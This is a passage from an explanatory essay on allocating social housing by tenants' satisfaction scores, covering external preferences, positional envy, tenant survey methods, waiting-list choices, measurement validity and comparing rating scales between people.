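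Philosophers have argued about a harsher version of this case for decades. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them. A utilitarian, who judges policies by the total of everyone's welfare, might have to favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by replying that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that even a weak aversion would outweigh the minority's suffering if the majority were large enough.

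Chang's answer is especially strong in housing, where neighbours usually outnumber the newcomer. The 120 households in a tower block would keep A out just as surely as the 12 did, even if each lost only 0.02 points.

The scores alone cannot show what is wrong with this result. Amartya Sen illustrated this with two imaginary societies, which Chang also describes. In both, one person gains at another's expense, and the gains and losses are the same size in each society. In one, the government has redistributed wealth to the poorer person, and in the other it has let the person who gains torture the other for pleasure. Anyone who looks only at the welfare totals must treat the two societies as equally good. The same problem arises with a housing survey. If one neighbour's score drops by a point because of noise through a thin wall, and another's drops by a point because she has heard where A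 used to live, the allocator receives identical numbers.

### Filtering out preferences about other people

One response is to remove some preferences before adding up the rest. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. According to the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, he thought that equal consideration for everyone requires ignoring external preferences, because counting them is a form of double counting. The neighbour's wish for a quiet flat counts once, and so does A's wish for H1. If the neighbour's wish that A go without also counts, the neighbour influences A's housing as well as her own.

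Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes. This seems harsh, but counting them would give homes to popular people. For example, B's family might belong to a large congregation that hopes the family will get H2, while A has no friends.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards other people, which does not oblige anyone to help one person hurt another.

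Robert Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering preferences", the title of a chapter in his *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. Critics might say that a utilitarian who launders preferences is tacitly relying on some other moral standard. Goodin's partial answer, which Chang cites in a note on Sen, is that information about why people want something is still information about their utilities. A utilitarian can therefore legitimately consider motives, but somebody still has to decide which ones to exclude.

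That decision gives the system's designer much power. According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, critics doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between personal and external preferences. A neighbour who objects to A may dislike homeless people, fear noise, or worry that her flat will lose value because buyers dislike homeless people. The last worry is about her own money but rests on other people's prejudice. Dworkin himself conceded that the two kinds of preference are sometimes impossible to separate. A designer who treats every complaint as prejudice can leave out real harm, such as threats on the stairs. An official could also use Harsanyi's list against applicants. If C gets H1 and A is bitter about it, the official could dismiss A's answer as resentment, although A has good reason to feel unfairly treated.

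The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raise a more technical objection, claiming that any objective that depends on something besides people's welfare must sometimes prefer an outcome that makes everybody worse off. Chang replies that a rule can give priority to unanimous preferences and apply its principles of fairness only when people disagree. Kaplow and Shavell's objection would rarely matter in housing allocation, since someone who loses a home because the neighbours dislike them is unlikely to agree to that outcome.

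A council can avoid most of these judgements about motive by leaving neighbours' views of particular applicants out of the objective and adding a constraint that no applicant may lose a home because others dislike the applicant's group. It can deal with noise and threats by enforcing tenancy conditions, on evidence and against any tenant. Some neighbours will have predicted trouble correctly and will have to live with it until the landlord acts, but that seems a better risk than letting a majority vote, in effect, on who may live nearby.

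### When satisfaction depends on the neighbour's house

People also compare their homes with other people's. The most detailed evidence is in *The Paradox of the Joneses* (Bellet 2017), a study of suburban American homeowners. In any single year, people in bigger houses were more satisfied with their homes. But between 1985 and 2013, living space per person among people who had just moved to these suburbs grew by about 50 per cent, while their average satisfaction with their homes stayed flat.

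To test whether comparison explains this, Bellet combined the American Housing Survey for 1984 to 2009, which asks people to rate their home from 1 to 10, with data on three million houses from the property website Zillow. The sample had about 134,000 observations in 154 counties. He compared people in the same suburb and survey year who had moved in at different times and so had seen different amounts of building since they arrived. He also controlled for income, the quality of the house and how long people had lived there.

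Only the biggest tenth of new houses clearly affected other owners' satisfaction, which averaged 8.2. According to the draft's text, doubling the size of these houses lowers that satisfaction by 0.35 points, but the main coefficient, -0.29 on the logarithm of size, implies a drop of about 0.2. Doubling the size of an owner's own house raised satisfaction by about as much as doubling the biggest houses lowered it. The biggest houses had about twice as strong an effect on owners whose own houses were in the top tenth.

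The offset was weaker when Bellet followed the same households over time. Doubling the size of the biggest houses then lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points, less than half of what doubling the size of one's own home added. This estimate is probably safer because it removes stable differences between people, such as a generally cheerful outlook.

Later work makes it more likely that comparison is the cause. *The McMansion Effect* (Bellet, 2019; revised 2024) finds that very large new houses lower other owners' satisfaction with their homes but not with their neighbourhoods, and that the effect depends on how visible the houses are from the road. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Bigger isn't always better* reports that large houses do not have the same effect if they are hidden or were there before the owner moved in.

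The finding may not hold elsewhere. Foye (2020), in *Social construction of house size expectations*, used British and German surveys to test whether the amount of space people expected depended on the average living space in their region or on the size of the largest tenth of homes there. Neither had a consistent effect. However, his regions were very large. For the largest homes, he divided the UK into nine areas, one of which was the whole of Scotland, and people are unlikely to compare their homes with houses they never see. Neither study establishes how council tenants react when a neighbour gets a better flat.

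If households react to what others receive, a simple sum of scores becomes much harder to use. The four-household table gives each household one fixed score for each home, but C's score for the shared flat might fall when B gets H2. The allocator would then need a score for every household under every complete allocation.

Maximising total satisfaction would also lead to some strange decisions. Suppose a landlord can extend one house on an estate. The occupants would gain one point, and 20 neighbours would lose 0.1 each. The total would fall by one point, so the allocator would reject the extension even though nobody's home had got worse. If the extension already existed, pulling it down would raise the total. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Does inequality affect the way we spend?* points out that, in the extreme case where people care only about relative size, doubling every home would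 leave average satisfaction unchanged. Giving every overcrowded family more room would then count for nothing in the allocator's calculation.

Harsanyi's filter would remove the neighbours' loss of satisfaction if it comes from envy. But a tenant's satisfaction score may also fall because she sees a better flat and learns that her own is poor, which is useful information for the landlord.

Bellet (2017) also found that owners who lived farther from the biggest new houses, based on his estimates of their locations, were more satisfied with their homes but less satisfied with their neighbourhoods. The two effects were about the same size. These results suggest that an allocator designed to maximise satisfaction with the home alone could raise it by housing poorer tenants out of sight of better homes.

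## Measuring satisfaction by surveys and by choices

To measure satisfaction, a council can ask households how satisfied they are, or it can infer what they value from the homes they accept, refuse or wait for. Economists call the second method revealed preference.

### How England surveys its tenants

In England, landlords with at least 1,000 social homes must survey their tenants every year and publish the results as Tenant Satisfaction Measures. Twelve of the 22 measures come from the survey. The other ten, such as the share of repairs finished on time, come from landlords' own records. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures* sets out the rules for the survey, most of which guard against a particular source of misleading answers.

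The regulator fixes the wording of each question. The main one is how satisfied or dissatisfied tenants are, "taking everything into account", with the service their landlord provides. It includes both "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" so that neither seems to be the expected answer. This question must come first, because a tenant who has just answered three questions about a late repair may judge the landlord more harshly.

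Tenants choose from five answers, from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", and an interviewer has to read out all five. The published score is the percentage who choose one of the top two. This score is easy to understand but discards a lot of information. If a tenant's answer changes from "very dissatisfied" to "neither", the score stays the same, but if it changes from "neither" to "fairly satisfied", the score rises. The average of answers on a scale from 0 to 10 would register both changes.

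The timing of a survey also matters. Landlords are not allowed to count answers from surveys sent after a repair or a phone call, since those answers reflect a reaction to one event. Satisfaction with a new home tends to fade, which gives an allocator another reason to fix the survey date.

Most landlords survey a sample. If n households answer out of N, and a share p of them are satisfied, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

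1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The last factor shrinks the margin when the sample is a large part of the population. Housemark's report on Havering, in London, for 2025/26 uses 600 telephone responses from a population of 8,769 homes. With p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin, the formula gives 3.86 percentage points, as Housemark reports. The regulator required a margin of no more than 4 points from a landlord of that size.

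The margin of error covers only chance in who is sampled, not the risk that people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that people over 65 make up 30 per cent of a landlord's tenants but half of those who answer, and that 85 per cent of older tenants and 65 per cent of younger ones are satisfied. The raw score is 75 per cent. Weighting each group by its true share lowers it to 71 per cent. Weighting by age can't correct the score if the least satisfied tenants within each age group don't answer.

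### Telephone, post and internet

The Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures 2024/25* (2025) breaks down renters' overall satisfaction by how the landlord reached them.

| Method | Share of surveys (%) | Satisfied overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 8 | 80.4 |
| Face to face | 11 | 79.9 |
| Telephone | 62 | 71.3 |
| Text message | 2 | 63.2 |
| Internet | 16 | 61.6 |

Satisfaction was almost 19 percentage points higher among tenants who answered by post than among those who answered online. Politeness to interviewers may explain some of the differences between survey methods. When landlords' own staff or managing agents made the calls, 78.4 per cent of tenants said they were satisfied, compared with 71.1 per cent when outside contractors did. Politeness can't explain all of the differences, because tenants who answer by post have no interviewer and are the most satisfied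 of all. Age may also play a part. The regulator's National Tenant Survey found that older tenants are much more satisfied, and they may also be more likely to return a paper form. Landlords choose their own survey methods, so the table cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of who responds to it.

If the method does cause the gap, a landlord that moved half its surveys from the internet to the telephone would gain almost five points without improving its service. The regulator found a few landlords whose scores seemed to have risen partly because of changes like this. Such changes can also lower scores. Newham, the borough with the allocation prototype, interviewed 1,012 tenants in the winter of 2025-26, and Newham Council's *Performance and Statistics* partly attributes the fall in some of its scores to changes in how it collected feedback.

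The latest national results, for 2025/26, came out on 5 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Social Housing Satisfaction Rises in England; Low-Cost Ownership Score Is 49.8%* (2026) reports that the median landlord's score among renters rose from 71.8 to 74.2 per cent. The figures cover 356 submissions from landlords and almost 500,000 tenants. Inside Housing's *RSH says small annual increase across all TSM scores* reports that scores rose for every method of collection, including a two-point rise to 73 per cent by telephone. A shift between methods therefore can't explain the whole rise. The year before, the median rose by half a point while the telephone score did not change, and the regulator thought changes of method explained at least part of the increase.

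Tenure makes an even larger difference. Among people in low-cost home ownership, most of whom own a share of their home and rent the rest, the median score was 49.8 per cent. Their landlords have fewer duties to do repairs, so these residents are partly rating a different service. In 2024/25, 68.5 per cent of council tenants were satisfied, compared with 75.4 per cent of tenants of other registered landlords. But the National Tenant Survey found no significant difference between the two types of landlord after accounting for tenants' age, the landlord's size and the location.

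### Why a landlord's score does not show who should get a home

The survey is meant to help tenants and the regulator judge landlords. According to an excerpt from the Regulator of Social Housing's National Tenant Survey, landlords' service affects overall satisfaction more than the characteristics of the tenant or the property do. This suits a measure of landlords, but it makes the score nearly useless for choosing who gets H1 and who gets H2, since the same landlord runs both.

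The survey also covers only households that already live in the landlord's homes, so it misses A if A is in a shelter run by somebody else. The score does not estimate how a tenant would have answered in another home, so it cannot show whether the tenant gained from the home they were given. Since older tenants give higher ratings, an allocator built to raise the score would favour older applicants even if a younger family had far more to gain from the home.

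A council could write a better question and put it to everyone on the waiting list, but it would have to rely on individual answers, which are much less steady than averages. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, draws the standard distinction between systematic errors, which push results in one direction and make a measure less valid, and random errors, which make a measure give different results when repeated and so make it less reliable. Researchers check for random errors by measuring test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's answers on one occasion match their answers on another.

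The economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women's answers about life satisfaction in the two interviews had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. Few lives change much in two weeks, so much of the gap is probably noise. Krueger and Schkade thought the measure was reliable enough for much research, particularly for comparing group averages.

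An allocator compares individuals, so random error in one person's answer matters. The typical error is s × √(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the reliability. If s is 2 points and r is 0.59, the typical error is 1.3 points. Random errors of this size in A's and D's ratings of their present homes would make D's 2-point gain from H1 look larger than A's 4-point gain roughly one time in seven. Averaging each person's answers from several occasions would reduce this risk, as would treating small differences as ties.

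The regulator requires landlords to keep survey answers confidential so that tenants feel able to answer honestly. Only the staff who compile the measures may see identifiable answers, unless the tenant consents or the landlord has another lawful basis for sharing them. A council that used the answers to allocate homes would have to link them to names, and applicants would soon realise that a low score might get them a flat.

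### Inferring value from the waiting list

People give something up when they choose, so choices are harder to fake than survey answers. Social housing has no market price to show how much applicants want a particular home, but the time they are willing to wait for it can show this instead.

Suppose an applicant can join a five-year waiting list for one estate or a two-year list for another. Let v be the yearly value to her of living on an estate instead of where she lives now, t the wait in years, and β the discount factor, which is the value of a benefit next year as a fraction of its value today. She picks the estate with the larger v × β^t. If β is 0.95 and she chooses the five-year wait, the first estate must be worth at least 1/0.95³, or 1.17, times as much to her as the second. One choice gives only a lower bound on this ratio, but a researcher can estimate the values themselves from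 thousands of choices by people facing different waits.

In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) inferred housing applicants' preferences from their choices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's housing authority supplied records of who applied over five years and which developments they chose. Applicants first pick up to three waiting lists, then choose again after receiving new information about the waits.

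People who apply are not typical of those who could, so Waldinger used census survey data to estimate who was eligible. He then simulated the waiting list to work out how long applicants could have expected to wait, and searched for the preferences that would make simulated applicants choose as the real ones had. A group's application rate helps to show how much it values getting any public housing. The combinations of waiting lists that people choose help to show which developments they prefer, and their reaction to news about waits helps to show how patient they are.

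The applicants were patient and had strong preferences. Living in the first-choice development instead of the second was worth $563 a year in cash to the median applicant. Fifteen per cent would accept no more than three developments. Half preferred any development to their present situation, and these applicants had much lower incomes and worse alternatives than the rest.

### The cost of taking choice away

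These differences create a dilemma for a housing authority. New York lets applicants wait for a development they like. Miami offers applicants the first home that becomes available and removes anyone who declines from the list. When applicants can't choose a development, those with a tolerable alternative are more likely to refuse, which leaves more homes for people who will accept any home. But the people who do accept often end up in homes that don't suit them.

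For example, suppose that of the four households, A is first on the list and B is second, and H2 falls vacant shortly before H1. If they can choose, A waits for H1 and B takes H2, and together they gain 8 points. Under Miami's rule, A takes H2 rather than lose its place on the list, B gets H1, and they gain only 4 points.

Waldinger simulated housing allocation in Cambridge with and without a choice of development, keeping the city's existing priority rules. Without choice, tenants' average income fell from 18,252 dollars to 16,903, so more of the housing went to poorer people. The share of tenants living in their first-choice development fell from 52 per cent to 8. The value of each home to its tenant, measured as the cash payment the tenant would value equally, fell by more than 30 per cent.

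This looks like a large sacrifice for lowering average income by 7 per cent. However, the income figure understates what the poorest gain, because the people who accept any home also have worse alternatives in ways that income does not capture. Giving priority to lower-income applicants reaches them with a smaller sacrifice. In the simulations, it changed who got the homes but had little effect on how well tenants and homes matched.

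Waldinger therefore treats removing choice as a last resort. With moderate inequality aversion (the parameter that sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone badly off), the best system for Cambridge gives priority to poorer applicants and lets them choose. Keeping that priority but removing choice is best only when inequality aversion is very high. Los Angeles gives priority to higher-income applicants and allows no choice. In Cambridge, that combination would not be the best system at any level of inequality aversion.

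The results depend on two assumptions that cannot be tested with the records. Waldinger assumes that households would not change their incomes to gain priority. He also assumes that, among applicants who look alike in the data, an extra dollar would do more for those who value housing assistance more. This is plausible on average, but the applicants' choices don't establish it. One applicant may badly want a flat because she sleeps in a car, and another because she loves the neighbourhood, and both may wait equally long. The second assumption affects whose gains count most in the simulations.

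### Dutch homes in the wrong hands

Researchers can also compare the homes of public tenants with those of similar people who pay market prices. *Quantifying Misallocation of Public Housing* (Buurma-Olsen, Koster and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, does this with national records. It measures the amount of housing by a home's market value. If families with children live in more valuable homes than couples without children in the private market, but in less valuable ones in public housing, the method counts public homes as misallocated.

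The homes of Dutch public tenants differed in value by an average of about 14,000 euros, or 7.5 per cent of the value of an average public home, from those they would have had under an efficient allocation. Older and larger households had too much housing, and young and single people too little. Households headed by someone aged 25 to 35 had about 25,000 euros too little housing. Yet the estimated welfare loss was only 64 euros a year per household, or about 134 million euros a year across the sector's 2.1 million households.

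Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 14,000 euros is part of the price of a building, while the 64 euros is a yearly loss. And most of the misallocation is a transfer, since one household enjoys the housing that another lacks. The loss is only the difference between what the two would pay for it.

In an invented example, a year's use of a home costs 5 per cent of its value, so 14,000 euros' worth of housing costs 700 euros a year. An older couple has 14,000 euros' worth too much housing and would pay 636 euros a year to keep the excess. A young family has 14,000 euros' worth too little and would pay 764 euros a year to get it. Moving the extra housing from the couple to the family creates a benefit of 128 euros a year, or 64 for each household. The young family might feel the lack of a bedroom very keenly, but the calculation subtracts the older couple's enjoyment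 of their spare one from the family's loss.

The Dutch system should produce fairly good matches, because applicants can refuse a home without losing their place in the queue. But the 64-euro figure leaves out a great deal. The study covers only households already in public housing, so it excludes people still waiting, often for more than ten years. It also holds income and wealth constant, partly so that intended help for the poor does not count as misallocation, and partly because this kind of test can find misallocation even between two private markets, where there should be none. Removing income and wealth from the comparison made this false signal negligible.

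Market value also fails to show when another home of the same price would suit someone better. If D lives in an upstairs flat worth 190,000 euros and could have had a step-free one worth the same, the Dutch method shows no mismatch. Waldinger's method would detect D's preference if D had a chance to choose.

### What surveys and choices each miss

A choice shows only which of the available options someone preferred. If A accepts H2, then H2 seemed better than the shelter, but A might have accepted a much worse flat. Acceptance is especially weak evidence of satisfaction under Miami's rule, where refusing means leaving the list. Staying in a flat can also be weak evidence. Dutch landlords check a household's income only when it moves, so a tenant who has stayed for years may love the flat, or may now earn too much to get another.

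It is harder to measure what people want if they never apply. Only about a quarter of eligible households applied for public housing in Cambridge during the study. In records of this kind, people who have never heard of the list look much like people who do not want a home. A survey can reach those who have never heard of it if the council knows where to find them.

Surveys can also reveal regret. People choose based on what they expect, and the evidence on home buyers and commuting suggests that their expectations are often wrong. A rating given a year after the move reflects what living there is like, but people can rate only homes they have lived in. Neither method settles who speaks for B's family, because one person fills in the application and one person answers the survey.

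### Checking that a measure captures what it should

A designer who has picked a measure still has to check whether it measures satisfaction with a home or something else. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted a framework from measurement theory for computer systems. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's quality, and construct validity is how well a measure captures it. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises the framework's seven components. The right-hand column below applies them to a housing satisfaction score.

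| Component | A good sign for the score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Tenants find the question a sensible way to ask about a home |
| Content validity | The question covers everything that matters about a home, including space, access, cost and security |
| Convergent validity | People who rate a home highly also turn down chances to leave it |
| Discriminant validity | The score does not mostly track age, mood or opinions of the landlord |
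| Predictive validity | Low scores are followed by requests to transfer |
| Hypothesis validity | Scores rise when a landlord cures damp or a wheelchair user gets a working lift |
| Consequential validity | Using the score to allocate homes does not shut out a group or spoil the answers |

A measure can work well for one purpose and badly for another. The main question in the Tenant Satisfaction Measures closely resembles one in the government's English Housing Survey, and scores depend heavily on repairs, as expected for a rating of landlords. But the question does not mention the home, so it fails as a measure of how well a home suits a household. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, so a council cannot rely on checks that someone else made for another use.

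Surveys and choices are most useful for checking each other. Suppose many tenants wait years for a home on a particular estate and then rate it 4. The council should ask them why before it trusts either source. If they complain that the bus journey is longer than they had imagined, their choices were mistaken and the ratings are the better guide. If they complain that the landlord doesn't answer calls, the flats may suit them well, and their ratings reflect the landlord's service.

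## Comparing one person's score with another's

Suppose two applicants each rate their life at 7. One gives a 7 to anything she has no complaint about, while the other has never rated anything higher. He may be much more satisfied than she is, but the allocator receives the same number from both.

An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's satisfaction, or a change in it, is greater than another's. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* gives two conditions for comparing scores at face value: each person's steps on the scale must be equal, and each point must mean the same thing for everyone. An allocator can sometimes manage with less, so three questions need separate answers:

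- Levels: does A's 3 stand for less satisfaction than B's 4?
- Gains: is a rise of one point worth as much to C as to A?
- Steps: for any one person, is the change from 2 to 3 as large as the change from 7 to 8?

If a gloomy applicant's scores are all two points too low, they understate how satisfied he is but still measure his gains correctly. If everyone used the same scale but its steps were larger near the bottom, scores would show who was more satisfied, but a one-point gain would be a larger increase in satisfaction for someone at 2 than for someone at 7.

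### Why rankings are not enough

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can prove that one person is more satisfied than another. He told the story of a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the man but thought that science could not refute him, because treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption too. Many economists concluded that they should use only each person's ranking of the options.

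A majority vote based on people's rankings can fail to pick a winner. Suppose three households vote on plans X, Y and Z for a vacant block. From best to worst, the first household ranks them XYZ, the second YZX, and the third ZXY. Two households prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every plan loses to another.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for society and also meet four conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people hold. It must rank one option above another if everyone does. Its order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail.

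Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one home to another, as the four households showed. So if A and C both want H1, a rule that treats them alike cannot choose between them. Some housing systems use rankings alone, for instance by letting applicants choose among vacant homes in list order. But then the list determines whose wishes come first, and the council wanted satisfaction to determine that.

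Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result depends on how little information the rule uses. Adding how strongly each person feels does not by itself remove the impossibility. A might report gaining a third more from H1 than from H2, but the council could not tell from this how A's gain compares with C's. If the council can also compare people's levels of satisfaction or their gains, some formulas satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

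### What a sum needs and what leximin needs

A council that ranks allocations by adding up people's scores must be able to compare how much each person gains, but not how high each person's scores are. Suppose D rates everything harshly, and each of D's scores should be two points higher. Correcting them raises the total for every allocation by two, so the ranking does not change.

The same correction changes the result under leximin, the rule that ranks allocations by the worst-off person, then the next worst-off, and so on. With the original scores, leximin gives H1 to D and H2 to A. With two points added to D's scores, it gives H1 to A and H2 to B. D's present flat then scores 4, the same as B's, so D no longer starts as the worst off.

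Leximin has a different advantage in that it works even if the steps on the scale are unequal. As long as everyone shares the scale, a higher score still means more satisfaction, so leximin chooses the same allocation as it would with equal steps. Maximising the total may lead to a different allocation, because the total depends on the size of the steps.

| What the council can compare | Can it use a sum? | Can it use leximin? |
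|---|---|---|
| Levels only | No | Yes |
| Gains only | Yes | No |
| Levels and gains | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Harsanyi's theorem, an argument for adding up people's scores, does not supply the missing comparisons between people. A council should not use a formula if it cannot defend the comparisons that formula requires, though which formula to choose is a separate question.

### Bond and Lang's objection to averages

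Economists long thought that unequal steps did not matter much in practice. Fabian (2024) traces this confidence to an influential 2004 study, which found that it made little difference whether researchers treated life satisfaction answers as quantities or only as a ranking. But Fabian points out that the two statistical methods usually rest on closely related assumptions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions are right.

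Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers on such scales almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. For example, suppose everyone in group P answers 5, while half of group Q answers 2 and half answers 7. P's average is 5 and Q's is 4.5. But if an answer of 7 stands for 10 units of satisfaction, while 2 and 5 still stand for 2 and 5 units, Q's average is 6 and P's is still 5. Higher answers stand for more satisfaction on both scales, and the answers alone cannot determine which scale is correct.

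In an empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), Bond and Lang reverse nine well-known findings with this kind of method. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries on one version of the scale and last on another. Stretching either end of the scale gives more weight to the people at that end. Choosing a scale can therefore seem technical but have the same effect as choosing how much priority to give the worst off.

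One of the nine findings concerns the American rehousing programme Moving to Opportunity. Years later, 26 per cent of those who had moved with its special vouchers called themselves very happy, compared with 24 per cent of similar people in the control group. Among the movers, 17 per cent were "not too happy", compared with 29 per cent of the control group. Bond and Lang show that the control group could still have been happier on average, under distributions of happiness less skewed than American incomes. They suggest that most people may have benefited from moving, while a few who had been extremely happy lost something they could not replace.

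Assigning different numbers to the three answers cannot produce this reversal by itself, because more of the movers gave the top answer and fewer gave the bottom one. The control group can lead only if people who all answered "very happy" differed greatly in how happy they were. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) provide evidence in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that such hidden differences are a minor problem. When they asked about life satisfaction on both a stepped and a continuous scale, the two versions gave almost identical statistical results.

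Bond and Lang also tested the hypothesis that different groups turn feelings into answers in the same way, and rejected it wherever they had the necessary data. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a particular skewed version of one, so a rejection may instead mean that this assumption is wrong. Even so, a council should not assume that all its applicants use the scale in the same way.

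### How evenly people use the scale

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many findings are much harder to reverse than Bond and Lang suggest. They developed a test for whether stretching the answers could change which group leads. For each point on the scale, a researcher compares the share of each group that answers at or below it. If one group has the smaller share at every point where the groups differ, no stretch can put it behind. P fails this test because it has the smaller share at 2 or below (nobody, compared with half of Q) but the larger share at 5 or below (everyone, compared with half of Q).

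In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German data. They also argued that people use these scales approximately linearly, with roughly equal steps.

Evidence for this comes from what people do after they answer. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people for decades. They found that the lower people rated their neighbourhood, job or partner, the more likely they were to leave, and that the relationship was close to a straight line. This supports the idea that the steps between scores are equal, if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with actual dissatisfaction, which the data cannot establish. Kaiser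 noted in INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour* that nobody had yet checked whether the pattern differs between groups, such as men and women. It could well differ for social housing applicants, who often cannot afford to leave a home they hate.

Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the steps between scores more directly. In April 2026 they asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then to space the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The numbers started in random positions so that the screen did not suggest equal spacing.

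The researchers summarised each person's spacing in an index from 0 to 1. An 11-point scale has ten gaps, each measured as a fraction of the whole line. The index is the standard deviation of these gaps divided by 0.3, the largest standard deviation possible. Equal gaps give 0, and a single gap covering the whole line gives 1. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections for careless placement and for the more than a third of people who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods gave averages from about 0.12 to 0.24.

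The stretch that put Q ahead of P is no more extreme than this. If the two steps between 5 and 7 are worth 2.5 units each and every other step is worth 1, the index is 0.15. The ranking of P and Q is unusually easy to reverse, though, because their answers are spread so differently. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. Stretches with an index of up to 0.20 could reverse the direction of about a quarter of these estimates. Such stretches could reverse almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

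This helps researchers who want to know whether something makes people more or less satisfied. An allocator weighs one household's gain against another's, so it also needs the relative sizes of effects, which are much less certain. Using one American data set, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated the extra income that would offset the loss of satisfaction associated with unemployment. The estimate was about $226,000 a year assuming equal steps, but it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 if the steps were unequal, with an index of up to 0.20.

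The four-household example is just as sensitive. Suppose everyone shares a scale on which the step from 2 to 3 is worth three units, the three steps from 4 to 7 are worth one each, and every other step is worth two. A's move from 3 to 7 and D's move from 2 to 4 are then worth five units each, so A no longer has a stronger claim to H1 than D, even though the index for this scale is only 0.11. If the step from 2 to 3 were any larger, D would get H1.

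Kaiser and Lepinteur did not find that people's scales generally bend this way. The uneven steps varied from person to person, with little connection to age, sex or income. Such differences may largely cancel out in a study of thousands of people, but a council comparing only A with D can't rely on that.

Some people use only a few points on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. If A rounded every answer to the nearest of these three numbers, A's 3 for the shelter and 7 for H1 would both become 5, and the four-point gain would disappear.

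### Correcting for how people use the scale

If people use scales differently, researchers can try to measure the difference and remove it. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) did this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. In one, people rated how dark a grey circle was, from 0 to 100. In others, they read about a situation, such as having a poor memory, and rated it as if it were their own.

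The method describes each person by two numbers. A "shifter" measures how high or low their ratings run, and a "stretcher" measures how much of the scale they use. Suppose the average respondent rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, while one woman rates them at 35, 50 and 65. Her rating is 25 + 0.5 × the average rating, so her shifter is 25 and her stretcher is 0.5. If she rates her life at 60, her score on the average person's scale is (60 − 25)/0.5, or 70. A gain of 10 points on her scale is a gain of 20 on the average person's.

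The correction assumes that she rates her life the way she rates circles, which is partly true. Among 3,358 American online workers, those who rated shapes higher also tended to rate their lives higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation between their ratings of the described situations and of their own lives was 0.39. That figure may be too high, since people may fill in missing details from their own lives, which would make their ratings of an imaginary life resemble their ratings of the real one. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use comes from general habits that affect all kinds of questions.

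Correcting for these habits barely changed the differences in life satisfaction between demographic groups, but it did change several results for anxiety. The largest effect was on inequality, as the variance in well-being fell by more than half once the researchers removed differences in scale use and random error. A council that favours people with low scores would therefore favour some whose scores are low only because of how they answer.

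The method works much better for groups than for individuals. Benjamin and colleagues found that with a realistic number of calibration questions, a corrected score for one person is biased and noisy. If the woman in the example had a true stretcher of 0.5 but the council estimated it at 0.4, her 10-point gain would count as 25 instead of 20. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other group statistics. A council could use the method to check whether its allocator disadvantages a group whose members give cautious answers, but not to decide between A and D.

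The evidence is also provisional. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, The Unjournal's set of reviews of the paper, Caspar Kaiser called it a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The Unjournal treats the paper as an interim version and plans to evaluate it again once it is revised with data from the Understanding America Study.

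### Rescaling each person's answers from 0 to 1

Engineers often use a simpler fix that needs no extra questions. They set each person's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1, and place the others in proportion:

rescaled score = (score − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

This removes any difference in shifters and stretchers, and it gives the following scores for the four households.

| Household | Present home | H1 | H2 |
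|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

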